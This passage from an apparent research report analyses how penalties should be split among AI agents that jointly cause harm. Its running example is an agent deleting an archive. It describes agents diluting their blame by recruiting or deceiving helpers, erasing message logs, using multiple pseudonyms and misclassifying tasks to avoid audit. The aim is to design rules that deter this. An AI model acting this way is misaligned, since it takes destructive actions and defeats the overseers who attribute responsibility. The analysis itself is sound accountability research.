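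Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents must leave a record of how they delegate, because the work they do for one another is currently too opaque for robust oversight, and observers can't easily tell incompetence from malice. They propose strictly enforced auditability, so that investigators can attribute both successes and failures. Before starting a task, agents would agree on a formal contract that sets out roles, resource limits, how much autonomy the recipient has, who monitors the work and what happens after a breach.

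They are particularly concerned about chains in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A harmful misunderstanding can pass down such a chain if each agent acts as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context that they should challenge it or refer it to a human. Such a challenge would be good evidence for the eligibility test. If B asked why the archive had to go and A answered, the exchange would show what B knew. If B could have referred the request to a human, that would help show that it was free to refuse.

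These records are mainly meant to get legitimate tasks done safely, though they would also help with blame. A contract identifies who assigned a task, but someone else may have instigated it. In the authorisation loophole, A could draft a contract that names D as the delegator and itself as the recipient, and D might sign it without much thought. The contract would then be evidence in A's favour. Investigators would need the earlier messages, including any in which A suggested the deletion to D.

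The same applies to the markets that Tomašev and colleagues envisage, where delegators advertise tasks, other agents bid, and the parties can negotiate in ordinary language before committing. Suppose A advertises for help with freeing up storage, and B suggests deleting the archive during the negotiation. The final contract would show that A hired B to delete it, but only a record of the negotiation would show that the idea came from B.

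Some requests might leave no formal record. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents skip the full procedure for short, predictable tasks of little importance, because its overhead could exceed the task's value. Sending a delete command is short and predictable, but they list deleting a database among the irreversible tasks that need stricter "liability firebreaks", so they would presumably not exempt the archive. However, an agent that wants to dilute its blame has no reason to classify the task correctly or to use the official procedure at all.

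Privacy is another constraint, because activity logs may contain sensitive data. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could confirm an agent's progress anonymously or under a pseudonym, without disclosing the logs. But an agent with several pseudonyms could look like several independent recruits. The service would have to be able to link those pseudonyms to the agent after a harm, even if it normally kept the agent's identity secret.

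The designer also needs a rule for missing evidence. Suppose the investigators think there is an 80 per cent chance that A recruited B, a 10 per cent chance that B recruited A and a 10 per cent chance that they acted independently. With duplicate commands and both rules in force, A's expected share is $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. If A erases the messages and the investigators then think each agent is equally likely to have recruited the other, A's expected share falls to 1/2. At a penalty of 12 per unit, erasing the messages reduces A's expected penalty by 4.2.

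Triantafyllou and colleagues' cautious method makes this worse. If A may have recruited B, but B may also have recruited A, the lowest share compatible with the evidence is zero for both, so nobody bears any blame for the archive. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each would bear 1/2 despite the same uncertainty.

The designer could presume the worst of whichever agent controlled the missing record, but that would penalize an innocent agent whose log was lost through a technical fault. Storing requests between agents where no participant can alter them would be safer. This would not capture requests made outside the monitored channels, and for those the designer may have to use the ordinary Shapley value and accept that A can dilute its blame.

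## Charging the recruiter more, in formal rules and in law

A designer who wants willing recruits to keep a share of the blame can count them as contributors and hold A responsible for more. The designer can do this in four ways: set a minimum for A's share, add a separate charge for recruiting, give A a larger weight in the division, or make every participant liable for the whole loss. Each has a counterpart in existing law.

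As before, the games start after the recruits have agreed, use Mu and Najib's baseline, and set the harm to 1. Shares and penalties without a cited source are this report's own calculations from the published definitions.

### A minimum share for the recruiter

The standalone floor requires that A's share never fall below what A would have borne acting alone. This would remove the gain from recruiting directly, but no rule can satisfy the floor together with efficiency and symmetry. To prove this, take the plan in which A and B each send a command that would be enough alone, so that $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. The requirements are then:

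- *The floor.* A would have borne 1 by acting alone, so $\varphi_A \geq 1$.
- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to 1, so $\varphi_B = 1 - \varphi_A \leq 0$.
- *Symmetry.* A and B are interchangeable, so $\varphi_A = \varphi_B$.

No pair of numbers meets all three. The proof doesn't use the dummy property or additivity, so dropping either would not remove the impossibility. In the impossibility result of Triantafyllou and colleagues, by contrast, a designer could avoid the impossibility by dropping the dummy property.

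The blame game $v$ would be the same if B had recruited A, so one solution is to give the rule a record of who recruited whom. Symmetry would then apply only to agents with the same place in that record. If the total stays at 1, A bears 1 and B bears nothing. Combining the permission and response rules gives the same result.

The other solution is to let the total blame grow. If there is a record of who recruited whom, A bears 1 and each of its $k$ recruits keeps a share of $1/(k+1)$, so the total is $1 + k/(k+1)$, which is less than 2. Without a record, the rule has to treat everyone as a possible recruiter, so each agent whose command was enough bears 1 and the total is $k+1$.

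Under English criminal law, the total blame can grow. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime is an accessory. Prosecutors can charge an accessory as if they had committed the crime themselves, even if the person who carried it out is never convicted. If that person is also guilty, their guilt does not reduce the accessory's.

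The floor is based on the share A would have had acting alone. If A could not have deleted the archive alone, that share is 0 and the floor does nothing. In the plan with the key, for example, A's share drops from 1/2 to 1/6 when it recruits C as a possible replacement for itself. A stricter floor could say that no new recruit may lower the recruiter's share, which would keep A at 1/2. But if the total stayed at 1 and the rule had no record of who recruited whom, C would also get 1/2 by symmetry, leaving nothing for B even though the plan cannot work without B's key.

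A can also create the first gap on purpose. If it gives B half of its password and erases its own copy of that half, it can no longer act alone. The designer would have to calculate the floor from what A could do before it began preparing the plan.

A recruiter has little reason to complain that its blame under the floor is too high, since it bears no more than if it had done the same thing alone. The rule treats recruits less evenly. A willing accomplice bears nothing if the total is fixed, while one of a hundred people who sent redundant commands bears a full 1 if the total grows and there is no record.

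### A separate charge for recruiting

The designer could instead leave the division of the loss as it is and add a second blame game for the act of recruiting. In that game, a group has the value $c$ if it contains A, and 0 otherwise. Everyone else is a dummy, so A bears the whole of $c$. By additivity, A's combined share is

$$\varphi_A + c$$

The recruits' shares stay the same, and the total rises to $1 + c$. A and B are no longer interchangeable in the combined game, because only A adds the extra $c$.

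To cancel A's saving, the charge must be at least $1 - \varphi_A$. If A has $k$ recruits and everyone has the same role, the minimum is $k/(k+1)$, which is 1/2 for one recruit and 3/4 for three. In the plan with the key, A's share is 1/6, so the minimum is 5/6. If extra participants never reduce the harm, A's share can't be negative, so a charge of 1 is always enough.

A smaller charge may be enough if finding recruits is costly. If the penalty is 12 per unit of blame and each recruit costs 1 to find, an equal plan with $k$ recruits needs a charge of $k/(k+1) - k/12$, which is highest, at 1/2, with two or three recruits. But the plan with the key still needs a charge of 2/3, and A might find recruits more cheaply than the designer expects.

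The designer could also charge A 1/2 for each recruit, which would cancel the saving in every plan but one. With two or more recruits, the charges add up to at least 1, the most A can save. With one recruit, A normally saves 1/2. The exception is a plan in which A persuades B to send the only command and then stands back, which saves A the full 1. The drawback is that the total charge becomes large when there are many recruits. With ten, A would bear 5 for recruiting in addition to its share of a loss of 1.

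A charge for recruiting could apply even if B refuses and the archive survives. Criminal law sometimes works like this. Krook, drawing on a 2006 report by the Law Commission for England and Wales, writes that people who encourage a crime may be liable even if it doesn't go ahead, though helpers generally are not.

Such a charge discourages A from asking, but it gives A no reason to stop once it has asked. Suppose the charge is 1/2, which amounts to 6 for A, and the deletion is worth 8 to A. If A has already persuaded B, it bears the 6 whatever happens next. Going ahead adds only another 6 for its share of the loss, which is less than 8, so A proceeds. If the charge applied only when the archive was lost, going ahead would add 12, and A would call off the deletion. A designer who wants to charge for failed attempts should therefore cancel the charge if A withdraws its request in time.

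The designer also has to decide what counts as recruiting. The legal threshold for encouragement is very low. Krook cites an English appeal case, *Giannetto*, in which the court said that a man who replies "oh goody" when somebody tells him they intend to kill his wife has given enough encouragement. He also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received the reply "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who wrote this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the judge noted that Chail already intended to kill before those conversations. The chatbot encouraged his plan but didn't start it or draw anybody into it. A charge of 1 for words like these would treat an agent that is too eager to please as if it had organised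 the crime.

*Longer sentences for organisers.* American federal courts add to the punishment of people who organise others. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026), a primer by the Commission's legal staff, sets out three increases in the offence level, a score that courts use to work out a recommended sentence:

| The defendant's role | Five or more participants, or an otherwise extensive activity | Any smaller activity |
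|---|---|---|
| Organiser or leader | 4 levels | 2 levels |
| Manager or supervisor | 3 levels | 2 levels |

The official commentary gives "concerns about relative responsibility" as the main reason for these increases. It lists "the recruitment of accomplices" among seven factors for identifying an organiser or leader, alongside planning, control over others and a claim to a larger share of the proceeds. Recruiting is evidence of the role, but it doesn't automatically bring an increase. If A merely asked an equal for a duplicate command, the result might depend on the court. Some courts require control over other participants, while the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit has held that somebody can be an organiser without it.

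These increases serve a different purpose from the recruiting charge. As Guttel's example of the two thieves showed, criminal law doesn't halve a sentence because there were two offenders, so the increase has no reduction to cancel. Under the Shapley value, the first $k/(k+1)$ of a charge only returns A to the blame it would have had alone, and only the amount above that resembles the American increase. A designer who used the size of the legal increase for the whole charge would probably set it too low.

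The increases also don't apply to a recruiter whose helpers all know nothing. The defendant counts as one participant but must have led or managed at least one other to receive any increase, and an unwitting helper doesn't count. In one case the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes, a lawyer wrote the key letter in a scheme to mislead federal investigators. The appeals court refused to count him as the fifth participant because he apparently didn't know that his client's statements were false. Unwitting helpers can still make an activity "otherwise extensive". To decide whether they do, several appeals courts ask how many of them the defendant organised with criminal intent, and whether their services were peculiar to the scheme and necessary for it. But a recruiter who deceives one helper and has no knowing accomplice gets no increase, even though deception was one of the main ways A could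 recruit without paying compensation.

### Giving the recruiter a larger weight

The ordinary Shapley value treats all joining orders as equally likely. In *On Weighted Shapley Values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) study a version that gives each player a weight. In an all-needed game, the players share the total in proportion to their weights, and additivity then fixes the shares in every other game. This version satisfies efficiency, additivity and the dummy property but not symmetry, so it looks like a natural way to charge a recruiter more while the total stays fixed.

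If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 1, A bears 3/4 of the blame when they split the password. But when each sends a command that would be enough alone, the game is $u_A + u_B - u_{AB}$, and A's share is

$$1 - \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The designer wanted to charge the recruiter, A, more, but A now bears less than the 1/2 it would have borne with equal weights, and the recruit, B, bears 3/4.

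The weights have this effect because they change how likely each joining order is. Kalai and Samet fill an order from the last place backwards. At each step, the chance of picking a player is its weight divided by the total weight of everyone not yet placed. A weight of 3 therefore gives A a three-in-four chance of joining last. The last to join completes the deletion when the password is split, whereas with two commands the first to join does all the damage, and A has only a one-in-four chance of joining first.

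They also show that, under certain conditions, a player's weight can stand for the number of people it represents. With a weight of 3, A counts as a group of three people, all of whom must join before A's command takes effect. This makes A more important when the plan can't go ahead without A, but less important when B can act first.

Kalai and Samet define a second family of rules that divides either-suffices games in proportion to the weights. It came from cost-sharing problems, where any one member of a group may be enough to make an expense necessary. Applying either family to a game gives the same shares as applying the other to the game's dual. The table gives A's share when A has weight 3 and everyone else has weight 1.

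| Plan | Equal weights | Weights for all-needed games | Weights for either-suffices games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Either A or B suffices | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B needed with A or C | 1/6 | 3/20 | 3/20 |

Choosing the family to suit the plan would solve the problem in the first two rows, but not in the third. There A makes the difference only if it joins after B and before C, and a heavy weight makes that less likely by pushing A towards one end of the order. If B and C keep a weight of 1, A's share in either family is $w/((w+1)(w+2))$ for a weight of $w$. This never rises above about 0.17, whatever the weight, so a recruiter who knew the rule would choose this plan.

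Larger weights make the mistake worse. In the all-needed plan, A's weight must reach 11 before its first recruit stops being worth the cost of 1. Under the same rule and weight, A's share with two separate commands is 1/12, so it pays 1 in penalties and 1 to recruit B. Its total is 2, compared with 7 under equal weights and 12 for acting alone.

Kalai and Samet stress that their axioms don't recommend any particular weights. They suggest considering bargaining ability, patience and past experience, which suit dividing a profit better than dividing blame.

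A heavier weight works as intended when A adds more harm to larger groups than to smaller ones, because joining later then raises what A adds. Price-fixing cartels are often like this. In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2021) propose using the Shapley value to divide damages among cartel members, and suggest in a footnote that weighted values may be necessary if one firm was the ringleader. They also think it plausible that each firm adds more harm as the cartel grows. If so, a heavier weight would raise the ringleader's share, though it would not work as intended in the archive case.

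### Liability for the whole loss

A designer can also make each participant liable to outsiders for the whole loss. Cartel members in the EU are *jointly and severally* liable, so a victim can sue any one of them for all its damages, including damages on goods it bought from another member. The firm that pays can then claim contributions from the others. A 2014 EU directive requires each firm's final share to reflect its "relative responsibility for the harm caused". Napel and Welter contrast this with American federal antitrust law, under which a firm that has paid can't claim contributions from the others.

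If A pays the full penalty of 12 in the archive example and then claims half of it from B, A ends up paying 6, the same as under the Shapley value. Making A liable for the whole penalty protects the victim, but the contribution claim restores the equal split, so A still saves by recruiting B.

Banning contribution claims doesn't necessarily stop dilution. If only one participant has to pay and each of $n$ participants is equally likely to be chosen, A has a $1/n$ chance of paying 12. Its expected penalty is $12/n$, the same as an equal share, so a risk-neutral recruiter would gain as much from this lottery as from an equal division. A ban stops dilution only if the recruiter is always the one chosen, or if everyone pays in full.

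Joint liability removes the gain from recruiting agents who can't pay. When each agent paid only its own share, recruiting B, which had nothing to lose, cut A's cost from 12 to 7. Under joint liability, A must also pay B's half, so A pays the full 12 plus the 1 it spent on recruiting. But A still saves 6 by recruiting an agent that can pay and doesn't know what it has joined, unless the designer also bars A from claiming money from anyone it deceived.

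A penalty that every participant pays in full is also unfair to some of them. The total rises to $12n$, and a minor helper pays as much as the agent that planned the deletion. If only one participant pays, claimants have a reason to choose the one with the most money, and that participant is over-blamed if it can't recover the others' shares.

### What cartel damages show about recruiting

Napel and Welter credit Schwalbe (2013) and Napel and Oldehaver (2015) with the idea of using Shapley shares to divide cartel damages. In their game, $v(S)$ is the overcharge a customer would have paid if only the firms in $S$ had colluded and the others had competed. Economists can estimate these hypothetical prices with the kind of market simulation they already use to assess mergers.

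They also give a form of the Shapley value that is easier to read than the usual one:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\bigl[\text{average harm by groups of size } s \text{ with } i - \text{average harm by groups of size } s \text{ without } i\bigr]$$

Each agent starts with an equal share of the blame, which then goes up or down depending on whether groups that include the agent do more harm on average than groups of the same size that don't. In the plan with the key, A starts with 1/3. No single agent can delete the archive, so groups of one don't change A's share. Among the pairs, A with B can delete it and A with C can't, for an average of 1/2, while B with C can, for an average of 1. The difference is −1/2, a third of which is −1/6, so A's share is 1/6. A designer can see from the formula that A's share fell because B and C can delete the archive without A.

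Two firms that form a cartel always bear half each, even if one is much larger, because either could have restored competition by leaving. With more than two firms, even identical ones can bear different shares of a particular customer's loss. Napel and Welter imagine cement plants spaced evenly around a lake, with a construction company on the southern shore suing for damages. A northern plant bears less of the blame than a southern one because, given transport costs, its membership had less effect on prices in the south. Shares under this kind of rule can reflect how much each member's participation mattered, but not who proposed the cartel.

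Cartels are also a poor test of dilution. A firm can't fix prices by itself, so its share is 0 until it has a partner, and prices usually rise as more firms join. Suppose any two of three firms can cause damage of 30 and all three together cause 90. The first firm bears 15 with one partner and 30 with two, so recruiting raises its share. If the third firm instead added nothing to the damage of 30, the first firm's share would be diluted from 15 to 10. The archive is like this second case, so the rules that work for cartels may not work for redundant delete commands. Napel and Welter also set aside how contribution rules affect the incentive to form a cartel, so their analysis doesn't show that Shapley shares deter anyone.

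Public fines for cartels are separate from these damages. Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the European Commission can increase the fine for a firm that led or instigated a cartel. This resembles the recruiting charge because it makes the instigator pay more without changing how the firms divide the damages.

### Helpers who do not know what they are doing

Unwitting helpers need different treatment because they deserve no share of the blame. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, which also inspired the eligibility test, the law treats the person who used them as having committed the crime directly. Krook describes an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, and the wife was not guilty.

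Krook expects AI agents to use helpers like this on a large scale. An agent could break a crime into tasks that each look harmless and hire a different person for each through an online marketplace. For a bank robbery, one person might rent a van and another might teach lock picking. If the plan needed the agent and three such workers, the agent's Shapley share would be 1/4. Treating the workers as innocent agents would raise it to 1.

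In law, however, there may be no one to bear the blame that the workers don't. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't have criminal intent. Its user may have asked for something lawful, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. Krook considers five scenarios, each with four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker). Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on something like knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine.

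The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine outcomes without liability belong to the AI agent itself, which is counted once for each scenario. The count also doesn't measure how often each scenario occurs, or how often all four parties escape liability together. The evidence for a gap is most convincing when a user gives a lawful instruction, the agent goes beyond it and the workers know nothing.

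A designer who reduces an agent's reward during training doesn't need a court to recognise it as a person, so this gap matters less for the archive. But another of Krook's objections does apply. If a penalty falls on one running copy of a model, a user can open a new session and start again, while a penalty on the whole model also affects copies that did nothing. The calculations in earlier sections assume that A will still be there to bear the penalty.

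Krook would close the legal gap partly by making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent. This would give workers a reason to ask questions, but it would also over-blame people who couldn't realistically have found out, and it could make ordinary errands look risky to anyone hired by software. Krook notes that under the existing doctrine of wilful ignorance, a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it may be guilty. This doctrine is narrower and doesn't penalize honest workers.

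### Naming one responsible agent in advance

The earlier proposal to name A as the archive's keeper and exempt everyone else from blame would stop dilution. Li and Schnedler also show that naming someone is pointless when only one team member has the power to get the others to contribute, because that member is responsible for a failure with or without a formal title.

This suggests that naming A adds little if A is the only agent able to organise a deletion and the designer knows it. Naming matters more when any of several agents could have started the plan, but that is also when it is most likely to pick the wrong one. If C recruits B and they delete the archive, A takes all the blame and B and C take none, so the rule does not deter a recruiter when another agent is the keeper.

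Accidents make the over-blaming worse. In the basic model, the team's output depends only on what its members do. Li and Schnedler say that a version with some randomness still works if outcomes aren't too volatile, but the manager must be willing to occasionally blame the named person for something that wasn't their fault. In the archive case, A is sometimes blamed for a faulty disk.

The designer could make a leader responsible for each joint task instead of a keeper for each archive. Agents that wanted to act together would register one of themselves as the leader, who would bear any resulting loss in full. A would then not be blamed for plans it never joined. But A could register a recruit that faces no penalty as the leader, so the designer would have to restrict the role to agents that face a penalty comparable to A's. Unregistered plans would still need one of the other remedies.

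### A harmless request under each remedy

A penalty aimed at recruiters may also discourage agents from asking for help when they should. Suppose A is about to run a routine clean-up that has a 10 per cent chance of deleting the archive by mistake. A can ask B to check the commands first, which lowers the chance to 2 per cent. Either of them could then have prevented a mistaken deletion, so they share the blame as they would for a split password. Suppose also that the penalty of 12 covers honest mistakes and that asking costs nothing. If A doesn't ask, its expected penalty is 1.2 and B's is 0. If A does ask, the expected penalties are:

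| Remedy | A's expected penalty | B's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Floor, total stays at 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Floor, total grows, with a record | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Charge of 1 if the archive is lost | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Charge of 1 for every request | 12.12 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 3 for A (all-needed version) | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Everyone pays for the whole loss | 0.24 | 0.24 |
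| A named in advance | 0.24 | 0 |

Of these remedies, only a charge for every request removes A's gain from asking, and it would stop A from consulting anyone. The charge that applies only after a loss is less harmful, but it can still discourage useful checks. A would bear 1.5 units of blame after a checked mistake and 1 after an unchecked one, so A asks only if B's check lowers the risk by more than a third. A charge of 1/2 avoids this, because A then bears 1 unit whether or not B checked.

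B's position may matter more. B isn't penalized if it declines to help, so any expected penalty for helping is a reason to refuse. That reason is strongest when each participant is penalized for the whole loss. If B is never penalized, even for a mistake, it has no reason to refuse, but also no reason to read the commands carefully. A small share of the blame for B, perhaps with some reward for checking, seems better than either extreme.

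The designer could also reserve the extra penalties for agents that knew they were asking for help with something harmful. English law takes this approach to accessories, who must intend to help or encourage the crime, as Krook explains. This would protect A's honest request for a check. But investigators would have to establish what A knew, and an agent that wanted the archive gone could call its request to B a routine check.
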